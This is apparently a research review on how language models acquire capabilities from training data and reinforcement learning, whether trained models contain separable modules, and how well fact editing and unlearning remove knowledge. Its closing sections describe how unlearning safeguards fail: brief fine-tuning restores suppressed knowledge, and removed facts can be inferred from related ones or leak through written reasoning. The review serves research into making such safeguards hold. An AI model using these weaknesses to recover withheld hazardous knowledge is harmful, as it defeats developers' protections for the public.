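| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Passages with translated pairs made up only 0.5% of the training examples, but removing them cut the smaller model's score by more than half. The larger model lost only 1.8 points, or 3.0 when the prompt included five examples. Translated pairs that were in the data by accident therefore explain most of what the smaller model could do in these languages, but much less of what the larger one could do.

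The larger model must have had other ways to learn to translate. Even when trained only on English data, it could translate from some languages, but only ones written in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggest that it used foreign text their filters had missed and similarities between languages. Nobody retrained the full-size PaLM without the translations in its data. If the loss kept shrinking as models grew, it would have lost even less of its ability, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to prevent a capability by filtering the data.

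### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning, and nobody designed transformers or next-token prediction to produce it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues varied the training data to see when it appears.

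The experiments used 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight characters with numerical labels, then one more character whose label a small transformer had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed by memorising labels. In "bursty" sequences, the last character had already appeared three times, so the model could also find its label in the sequence. The test for in-context learning used two characters that the model had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so memorised labels did not help.

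Models did better on this test when a larger share of their training sequences were bursty, and when the researchers raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. Rarity probably helped because memorising a label takes many repetitions, so when every character is rare, the model gains more from looking back at the sequence. In-context learning needed both bursty sequences and many rare characters.

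At first, the models that learned well from context were poor at remembering labels, and some lost part of their in-context ability as training went on. One model could do both only when some characters were much more common than others. When the frequency of the r-th most common character was proportional to 1/r^a, the best value of a was 1, which makes the tenth most common character a tenth as frequent as the first. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this pattern. The transformer design mattered too, since recurrent networks with the same number of weights never learned from context on the same data.

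In-context learning is a by-product in the sense that it wasn't part of the training objective. But it depends much less on luck than translation did in the smaller PaLM model, because nearly all text is bursty. For example, an article about an obscure person repeats a name that most other articles never mention. The models in this experiment also learned a procedure that worked on characters absent from their training data. These models were small and worked with images, so the experiment can't show that the same conditions produced in-context learning in large language models.

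### Documents that show how to do it

Some documents help a model to answer a question without containing the answer. To find them, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had affected the answers of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. An exact measurement would require retraining the model without each document in turn. An influence function approximates the result:

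influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of its answer, L is its loss on the document, and H describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. A document has a high score if adjusting the weights to predict it better would also make the answer more likely.

Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, writing out its steps. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. This wasn't simply because the answers were missing from the sample, since for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions the researchers found answers to individual steps in other sampled documents, which had little influence.

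Training documents that influenced a model's response to one math question tended to influence its responses to questions of the same type with different numbers. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included the formula or a program that computes it for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

This suggests that the model learned a procedure rather than storing answers, but the steps it writes may not match what it does internally, as with Claude's addition. Ruis and colleagues found that part of the similarity between questions came from the format of the written steps. They also sampled only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data, so they may have missed rarer and more influential documents.

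Code was overrepresented among the documents that most influenced answers to mathematical questions. Text from the question-and-answer network StackExchange appeared about ten times as often near the top of the rankings as in the training data, and other sources of code appeared about twice as often. These sources were similarly overrepresented at the bottom of the rankings, among documents that made the answers less likely. The study therefore shows that code influences these answers, but not that adding more of it would improve a model's reasoning.

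Controlled experiments have tested pretraining on procedural data, which is artificial and, like code, follows explicit rules. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that different kinds of procedural data improved different algorithmic skills. For multiplication, one kind gave better results than ordinary web text. Some other combinations of data and skill showed no benefit, so the content of procedural data seems to matter, as well as its formal structure.

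### Facts that no document states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model could locate a hidden city from its distances to known cities when each distance came in a separate training example. A few distances are enough, because the first places the hidden city on a circle around a known city, the second usually leaves two possible points, and a third rules out one of them.

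Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples for each of five cities, whose real names were replaced with labels such as "City 50337". The examples gave noisy distances and compass directions to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They then asked the model for the hidden city's country, its real name and what people ate there. The model could often answer that City 50337 was Paris, although no training example said so. Across ten fine-tuned copies, the model gave a city's correct answers consistently more often when the question named that city than when it named a different hidden city.

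The model probably made the inference during fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the city task when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in a prompt and didn't allow written reasoning. In another task, the model learned functions from separate pairs of inputs and outputs, and could then define some of them in Python and compute inverses.

These results are good evidence of learned structure. The model had to connect a new name to geography it already knew, and could then use its other knowledge of Paris, whereas the model in Xia's invented city had to work out a new layout. But the study tested only outputs, and the ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some functions, though GPT-4 did better on the tasks that both models attempted.

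*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) relates this to evidence that models can describe a behavior after training only on examples of it. In both cases, the model can state something that its training examples only imply. A model might therefore recover a dangerous fact from hints left in the training data, even if every sentence that states the fact is deleted.

### What reinforcement learning adds

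Reinforcement learning could teach a model things that no document states or implies, because it rewards successful answers whether or not anyone has written similar ones. In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with the correct one or running a program against tests.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this training mostly makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Their evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate for one problem is

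pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 1/2.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@100. Suppose a base model, meaning a model before reinforcement learning, solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and B in none, so average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. With 100 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has an 87% chance of solving B. Its average pass@100 is therefore 93%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

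Yue's group found a milder version of this pattern when they trained the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
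| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a 30-problem mathematics competition, a similarly trained model solved 19 problems within its allotted attempts, and the base model solved those 19 plus four more. Lucky guesses can't explain most of the base model's success. When the researchers read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, they found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The pattern also held in programming, where it is hard to pass every test by guessing.

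The evidence that training narrows what a model can solve is weaker. In the table, pass@1 on new problems hardly rises after step 150 while it keeps rising on the training problems, so part of the later decline in pass@256 may come from overfitting. On an easier benchmark, all six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared slightly raised pass@256. They also claim that every solution path of the trained models already existed in the base model, but their direct test covered only two problems, with 16 trained-model answers to each.

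They contrast reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one. Distillation raised their model's success rate no matter how many attempts it was allowed, so post-training can extend the range of problems a model can solve when the data contains something new to imitate.

### Skills at the edge of competence

Several replies report that reinforcement learning can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes staged training that brought a model to a 100% success rate on one family of artificial problems. It also cites an earlier study, ProRL, in which longer training improved results on puzzles the base model did badly on.

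*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can build new abilities by improving the simpler skills that a task combines. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so the full solution is out of reach in practice, and even pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is close to zero. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time.

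Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested when such gains occur. They pretrained small models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as in Yue's experiments. When they used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, pass@128 rose on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20.

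The pretraining data still set limits. In another experiment, the researchers varied the share of the pretraining data made up of very simple problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the second setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. A small amount of text in the pretraining data can therefore determine what later training can build.

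The usual training method explains why problems have to be neither too easy nor too hard. It samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer the signal

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one of eight answers is correct, it gets a signal of about 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the correct one. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this missing signal as the reason that standard training stays within the base model's range. A curriculum could get past this obstacle by starting with problems the model sometimes solves and moving to harder ones as it improves.

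The dispute has narrowed. A 2026 review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, still calls it unresolved but describes a consensus close to the findings of Zhang and colleagues. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points to evidence that models learn to combine skills from pretraining, but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. This is hard to test in large models because researchers seldom know which skills the models already learned in pretraining.

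### Problems that nobody had solved

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports an important counterexample to the idea that imitation strictly limits language models to proving what people have already proved. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. But AI companies have disclosed little about how many attempts lie behind such successes.

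The research organisation Epoch AI built a benchmark to measure this more systematically. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes its 68 problems. Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and can consult a collection of mathematics papers but not the internet.

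Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models tested solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

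Astra can't have memorised these proofs, because in August 2026 nobody knew a solution to any of the problems, and the training data of every model tested ended before then. So the strict version of the ceiling is false. A weaker version, that models can only recombine methods people have already published, could still be true, because Astra had learned from a vast amount of mathematics and had access to more, and a new combination of known methods can be enough to solve an open problem.

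The results don't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning either. Epoch did not test Astra's base model, which might have found some of the same proofs given enough attempts. A high pass@k is also more useful in Lean than in most tasks, because the checker can pick out one valid proof from thousands of failures.

Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and another in all four, so those successes didn't depend on a lucky attempt. Its other three solutions were less reliable, and 172 attempts at most of the remaining problems produced no proof. The attempts together cost more than $220,000.

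## Whether trained models contain separable parts

We can know which training data gave a model the ability to translate without knowing where in the model that ability is, or whether it can be removed without damaging something else. If the ability belongs to a module, that module should pass two tests. It passes the activity test if it is active when the model translates and inactive otherwise. It passes the removal test if disabling it makes the model worse at translation but not at other tasks.

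A part can pass the activity test but fail the removal test. A car's brake lights come on only when the driver brakes, but the car stops just as well without them. Similarly, part of a network may be active during a job without contributing to it, or may contribute something that other parts also supply. Removing a part that seems to serve one job may also harm others that nobody tested. The activity test also misses parts that every job uses, just as a search for parts active only during braking would miss the tyres.

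### Experts that handle prepositions

Mixture-of-experts models are a natural place to look for separable parts, because their engineers have already divided them into parts called experts. In each layer, a small network called a router gives every expert a probability for the current token, and the few experts with the highest probabilities process it. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion weights and 128 experts per layer, eight of which are active for each token.

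In the standard model, grouping tokens by the experts the router selected produced categories such as prepositions, definite articles and proper names. These experts do specialise, but an expert that handles "the" is needed in every subject, so nobody would want to remove it.

To test whether a few experts could handle a subject alone, the researchers ranked the experts by how highly the router scored them on sample questions, then kept only the top ones in each layer. With all its experts, the standard model scored 42.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores 25%. It lost about 10 percentage points when they kept 25% of the experts and about 15 when they kept 12.5%, which left it little better than guessing. With only eight experts per layer, the model answered a question about hours of sleep by writing "2005" repeatedly.

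### One pool of experts per document

Wang and colleagues then trained a second model, EMO, with the same design and data but a different routing rule. A document usually stays on one subject, so EMO chooses a pool of experts for the whole document, and each token can use only experts from that pool. Let p_t(i) be the router's probability for expert i at token t. For a document of T tokens, the pool D contains the d experts with the highest average probability

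p̄(i) = (1/T) Σ_t p_t(i)

The probabilities inside the pool are then rescaled to sum to one:

p̂_t(i) = p_t(i) / Σ_{j in D} p_t(j) if i is in D, and 0 otherwise

Each token goes to the k experts with the highest p̂_t(i).

Suppose a layer has four experts, each token uses one, and the pool holds two. In a document of two tokens, the router's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for the first token and 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 for the second. A standard model would send the first token to expert 1 and the second to expert 4. The experts' average probabilities across the two tokens are 0.35, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.25, so EMO's pool contains experts 1 and 2, the two with the highest averages. Within that pool, the second token's probabilities become 0.4 and 0.6, so it goes to expert 2.

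Two training choices made this work. First, the researchers calculated the usual penalty for using some experts much more than others over many documents at once. Calculating it over only a few documents pushes each document's tokens towards many different experts, whereas the pool is meant to limit which experts a document uses. Second, they drew a new pool size at random for each document. In a smaller experiment, a model trained with a fixed pool of 32 experts scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts but only 33.6% with all 128. With random pool sizes, the scores were 37.0% and 38.1%, respectively.

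EMO lost only about 1 point when the researchers kept 25% of its experts for a subject, and about 3 when they kept 12.5%. Its token groups corresponded to topics such as health, news reporting and US politics, although nobody had labelled the training documents by topic. The researchers could pick out a subject's experts using just one sample question with worked examples in its prompt.

The new rule may have a small price when the whole model is in use.

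| Benchmark | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests, average | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five question-answering tests, average | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scored lower than the standard model on the same four benchmarks whether Wang and colleagues trained both models on 130 billion tokens or a trillion. The differences are therefore probably not all chance, although they describe EMO as matching the standard model.

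Ordinary training did not divide this model's experts by subject, but a simple constraint during pretraining did, with little loss in performance. The constraint was less effective when the researchers applied it only during a final 50 billion tokens of training. With 16 experts per layer, that model scored 35.4% on MMLU, compared with 39.9% for EMO.

These experiments kept a subject's experts and discarded the rest, which differs from the removal test. They show that the kept experts are enough for the subject, but the discarded ones might be able to handle it too. The experts for biology might also overlap with those for chemistry, so that removing one subject would damage the other. Small sets of EMO's experts did worse on a category of miscellaneous questions than models of the same size trained from scratch, which suggests that the discarded experts hold something the kept ones lack.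 Wang and colleagues propose switching off experts for risky subjects such as biomedicine, but did not try it. Training that confines chosen knowledge to chosen weights is a more direct approach to removal.

### Clusters of neurons

A dense network has no experts. All its weights take part in processing every token, so researchers have to find any boundaries themselves.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for separable parts in T5, an older dense language model from Google. They measured how well each neuron's activity predicted the answers to 576 small classification problems, such as which sense of a word a sentence uses or whether a stated fact is true. They then used an existing method to divide each layer's neurons into clusters and counted the clusters that contained more neurons specialized for one kind of problem than chance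 would explain. For language tasks such as judging sentiment, 12.0% of the clusters met this test, compared with 0.7% when they grouped the neurons at random. For word senses, the gap was much smaller, 33.8% against 25.2%.

They also tested what the clusters do by adding random noise to the activity of those whose neurons best predicted the answers in four tasks. Disturbing 10% of the clusters in the last four layers, about 3% of those in the whole model, lowered accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model close to guessing. But accuracy also fell on five tasks that were not used to choose the clusters. The clusters evidently matter for language tasks in general, rather than each serving a single task.

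Zhang and colleagues restricted the last four layers of Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, either to the experts that specialised in a task or to an equal number that didn't, then fine-tuned the model. Its average score was 74.5 with the specialists, 72.8 without them and 73.2 with no restriction. Fine-tuning the other experts largely made up for losing the specialists.

Clusters may not match the way people would group tasks. In *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (2023), one cluster was heavily active in the tasks QQP and MNLI but barely active in MRPC and RTE. Yet in both QQP and MRPC the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in both MNLI and RTE it judges whether one statement follows from another. A second cluster was active in all eight tasks.

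### Units that respond to sentences

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences and when they read strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same comparison to language models, using 240 of each. They recorded each number in every layer's output vector as a unit, which gives 131,072 units in a model with 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096. The units whose values differed most between sentences and made-up words counted as language-selective.

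Disabling the top 0.125% of these units noticeably lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding in ten models, while disabling the same number of random units had little effect. With the top 1% disabled, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but with a random 1% disabled it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog."

The units therefore pass the activity test, and they clearly matter for language, but they fail the removal test because removing them also impairs other abilities. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe. A language model receives all its input as language, and according to AlKhamissi and colleagues, a model without its language units can't perform any task given in words because it can't understand the instructions.

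The same approach gave mixed results for other abilities. The researchers looked for units involved in demanding reasoning by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They expected disabling these units to harm performance on difficult mathematics problems most, but this happened clearly in only three of ten models. They found the expected pattern for units selective for stories about false beliefs in four models. The models had at most 13 billion weights, and the researchers used only one benchmark for each ability.

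### Four kinds of task in larger models

The strongest evidence for modules in dense networks comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), a study of six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. The tasks cover four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

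Instead of looking for active neurons, Han's group looked for neurons that affect the answer. They wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "The keys on the table", which needs "are", and "The key on the table", which needs "is". Each neuron i received the score

(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × ∂L/∂(activation)

where L measures how strongly the model prefers the original's answer. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the prompts and its response influences the answer. The researchers kept the top 0.1% for each task.

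Overlap here is the number of neurons on both tasks' lists divided by the number on either list. It averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two lists of 1,000 neurons would therefore have about 229 in common within a domain and 58 across domains. Tasks in the same domain share far more neurons, but most of the neurons on each list are still different.

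For the removal test, Han and colleagues found the top neurons for one task and interfered with them while the model did another. In the main experiment, they replaced each neuron's activation with the value it would have had on the alternative version of the second task's prompt. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't.

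The replacement method can miss neurons that the model needs. Suppose the problem is 86 + 15 and the alternative is 86 + 16. A neuron that responds to the plus sign has the same value in both, so replacing one value with the other changes nothing, even if the model can't add without that neuron. The method can also exaggerate a neuron's importance, because it adds evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. Setting the neurons to zero avoids both problems, although it can push a network into states that never occur in ordinary use. Han's group set neurons to zero in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and the table shows how many points accuracy fell.

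| Domain of the chosen neurons | Replaced, same domain (six models) | Replaced, other domains (six models) | Zeroed, same domain (one model) | Zeroed, other domains (one model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Zeroing the neurons was still selective, but it removed only a small part of each ability, so most of what the model uses for arithmetic or physical reasoning must lie elsewhere or have a backup. Interfering with more neurons does more damage, including in other domains. When the researchers replaced the top 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B instead of the top 0.1%, the average loss rose from 18.3 to 43.0 points within a domain and from 2.0 to 16.6 points in other domains.

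The evidence is also weaker for social reasoning, where the difference between same-domain and other-domain damage in the six models was not statistically significant. Shared vocabulary could explain some of the grouping, since physical problems mention materials and social ones mention feelings. Han's group checked this with GPT-2, an older model that can represent such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed a division between language and everything else but not among the three kinds of reasoning, which suggests that the finer division depends on the ability to do the tasks.

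The language results of Han's group and AlKhamissi's group seem to conflict because the two studies disabled different units. AlKhamissi's units distinguish sentences from gibberish, so a model needs them to read a question at all. Han's language neurons mostly determine details of grammar and word choice. Disabling them had almost no effect on reasoning, since a model that confuses "is" with "are" can still follow an argument. The reasoning results may differ because of the method, since activity is a poor guide to what affects an answer, or because of the larger models.

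Brains may divide up their work partly to save the energy that active neurons use. Nothing in a language model's training penalises it for using many neurons, so Han and colleagues suggest that models divide up their work to prevent interference between jobs. If two jobs share neurons, an update that improves one can damage the other. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

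### Neurons that every task needs

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons that a model uses across different kinds of task, the opposite of a module. They gave models four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task, and found the neurons that were among the most active on all four. They then switched off more and more of these, starting with the most active, until the model stopped working. They call the neurons switched off by that point "keystone neurons".

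The sets are tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 90 neurons (0.0072% of the total) lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.3% to zero. Accuracy on tests of mathematics, programming and multilingual problems also fell to zero. Switching off 90 random neurons left MMLU at 70.6%. The researchers chose the sets by looking for a collapse, so some collapse was inevitable. It is more surprising that so few neurons were enough, and that different groups of prompts led to nearly the same neurons, with 80% to 95% overlap in most models.

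A score of zero on a multiple-choice test is worse than guessing, so the damaged models had probably stopped giving usable answers. They had not necessarily lost what they knew. Qwen3-8B also scored zero on all four tests, yet it could still predict ordinary web text fairly well, with its perplexity rising only from 15.7 to 19.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between.

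The model depends on the neurons' exact values at each token, not just on a constant they supply to later layers. When Ji and colleagues held the neurons at their average values in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was still zero.

A model can contain both keystone neurons and the selective neurons that Han's group found. Keystone neurons make careless removal risky, because disabling every neuron that is highly active during chemistry questions may also disable some that the model needs for everything.

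### Scores that rise together

Researchers can also look for evidence of separable parts by comparing many models' test scores, without looking inside any of the models. If models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything, a single mechanism may lie behind all their abilities.

Psychologists study this question in people with factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores on different tests are correlated. The method needs many test-takers. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) explains that there had previously been too few capable language models to use it.

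Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found that all the abilities they measured were positively related. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. A second factor captured what tests of reading, writing and specialist knowledge had in common beyond the general factor.

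Later analyses of model scores found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found that one component also explained 75% of the variance across eight tests in Danish.

These figures don't show that the abilities share a mechanism. Suppose every model consists of two unconnected networks, one for translation and one for arithmetic. Developers with more money enlarge both networks and train both on more data, so small models average 30% on both tests, medium-sized ones 50% and large ones 70%. On each test, a model also scores 10 points above or below the average for its size, depending on what its data happened to emphasise, and the deviations on the two tests are unrelated.

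If there are equally many models of each size, size contributes [(−20)² + 0² + 20²] / 3 = 267 to the variance of each test, and the differences in data contribute 10² = 100. Only the part from size is common to both tests, so their correlation is

267 / (267 + 100) = 0.73

This happens to equal the average that Ilić and Gignac found. With 12 such tests and 12 unconnected networks, a single factor would account for 73% of the variance. Yet deleting the arithmetic network from any of these models would not affect translation, and the correlation among models of the same size would be zero.

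Size seems to be part of the explanation for real models. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more weights scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns, and concluded that other characteristics must matter too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* summarises an earlier analysis of 29 models, in which the main factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Under the quantization model, we would expect this correlation even if every skill were a separate unit, because a larger network learns more units of every kind.

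A general factor therefore helps predict how a model will do on a new test, but we can't use it to predict what will happen if someone disables part of the model. The six models that Han's group studied were about equally good at all four kinds of task, averaging 81% to 85%, but interfering with the neurons for one kind still hurt performance on that kind much more than on the others.

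## Attempts to remove or edit one capability

When Han's group set a task's most important neurons to zero, the model lost only a small part of the ability. A developer who wants to withhold an ability has to remove nearly all of it, keep everything else, and prevent a little further training from restoring it. Each attempt also tests whether the ability can be separated from the model's other abilities. The smallest target for such an attempt is a single fact.

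### Rewriting one fact

Suppose a developer wants a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME, a widely used editing method, changes one weight matrix W in a multi-layer perceptron. The matrix turns an incoming vector k, which stands for the tower, into an outgoing vector Wk, which carries information about it. ROME searches for an outgoing vector v that would make the model answer "Rome", then changes the matrix so that k produces v. In simplified form, the new matrix is

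W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v. For any other input vector u, the output shifts by (v − Wk) times kᵀu / kᵀk, which is zero when u is at right angles to k. Facts about unrelated subjects therefore stay almost the same.

The precision of the edit helps explain why related facts often don't change with it. ROME chooses v to make the model give one new answer. The model can still include the Eiffel Tower in a list of sights in Paris, because it retrieves that list from the vector for Paris.

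The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether editing a fact also changes the facts that follow from it, while leaving other facts about the same subject unchanged. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that on the model Qwen2.5-7B, ROME scored 0.145, and two later editors, AlphaEdit and WISE, scored 0.168 and 0.142. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored 0.438. A model can reason from a fact in its prompt, but editing the weights mostly changes one answer. Exchanging France and China inside Claude had wider effects because several answers depended on the representation it changed.

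Hase and colleagues (2023) found, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, that the success of an edit was essentially unrelated to where causal tracing located the fact. In causal tracing, a common way to look for where a model stores a fact, researchers garble the subject's name so that the model gets the fact wrong, then restore the original activations in one place at a time and see where this brings back the right answer. ROME and a related method, MEMIT, can change facts by editing layers 4 to 9 even when tracing locates the facts elsewhere. Hase and colleagues found the same lack of relationship with other ways of locating facts and other editing methods.

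An edit can probably succeed without changing the stored fact, by adding a signal strong enough to override it somewhere on the way to the output. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the editor found where the fact is stored, and the original may still be in the model.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning methods try to remove a whole body of knowledge from a trained model. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "unlearning", sets a strict standard. The resulting model should match one trained on the same data without the text to be forgotten. Many methods aim for something easier, such as making certain outputs unlikely or teaching the model to refuse. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between suppressing behaviour, weakening the internal representation, and true forgetting, which it calls an open challenge. It classifies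 most gradient-based methods as suppressing behaviour.

A simple example is gradient difference. Developers collect a "forget" set of unwanted text and a "retain" set of wanted text, then adjust the weights to lower

L = −L_forget + L_retain

where the terms on the right are the model's losses on the two sets. The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the unwanted text badly. A second method, MaxEnt, pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability on the forget set. A third, RMU, pushes its activations on that set in a random direction.

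Unlearning methods also damage knowledge they were not meant to remove. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, tested eight of them on the removal of hazardous biology from Llama3-8B-Instruct, using 352,961 questions on topics at various distances from the target. All eight lowered accuracy most on topics near the target and less on more distant ones. Removing virology, for instance, may make a model worse at questions about allergies. The pattern for each method was nearly identical in three other models. So the effects of weight edits tend to spread too little and those of unlearning too much, and we would expect neither result if the knowledge were stored in a module with clear boundaries.

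Unlearning is also often shallow. Brief further training can restore much of the suppressed knowledge, sometimes even when the new text is unrelated to it. A customer who adapts a model for ordinary office work could therefore undo a safeguard by accident. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes another weakness, which is that a model that no longer recalls a fact can often infer it from related facts. The paper proposes mapping the facts that support the target and unlearning enough of them that the target cannot be inferred from those that remain.

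Models that write out their reasoning add another difficulty, because the reasoning may reveal what the final answer leaves out. According to *REDaCT* (2026), one earlier method for such models made their reasoning collapse, often into endless repetition, on at least 95% of the prompts about the forgotten material.

### Copying the behavior into a fresh network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether unlearning would last if it changed a model's behavior perfectly. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs was close to zero. They also trained a randomly initialized network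 to match the oracle in the same way.

All three models now behaved almost identically, and none could handle Korean. But when the researchers trained them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the researchers tried to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division.

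The experiment shows that two networks can agree on nearly every output while one still holds most of what it needs for a missing ability, so a developer can't tell them apart by testing answers alone. It also suggests that developers could apply ordinary unlearning to a model and then train a fresh network to copy its outputs, a form of distillation. The copy learns the behavior without the knowledge left hidden in the unlearned model. These copies relearned the ability much more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen the forbidden text.

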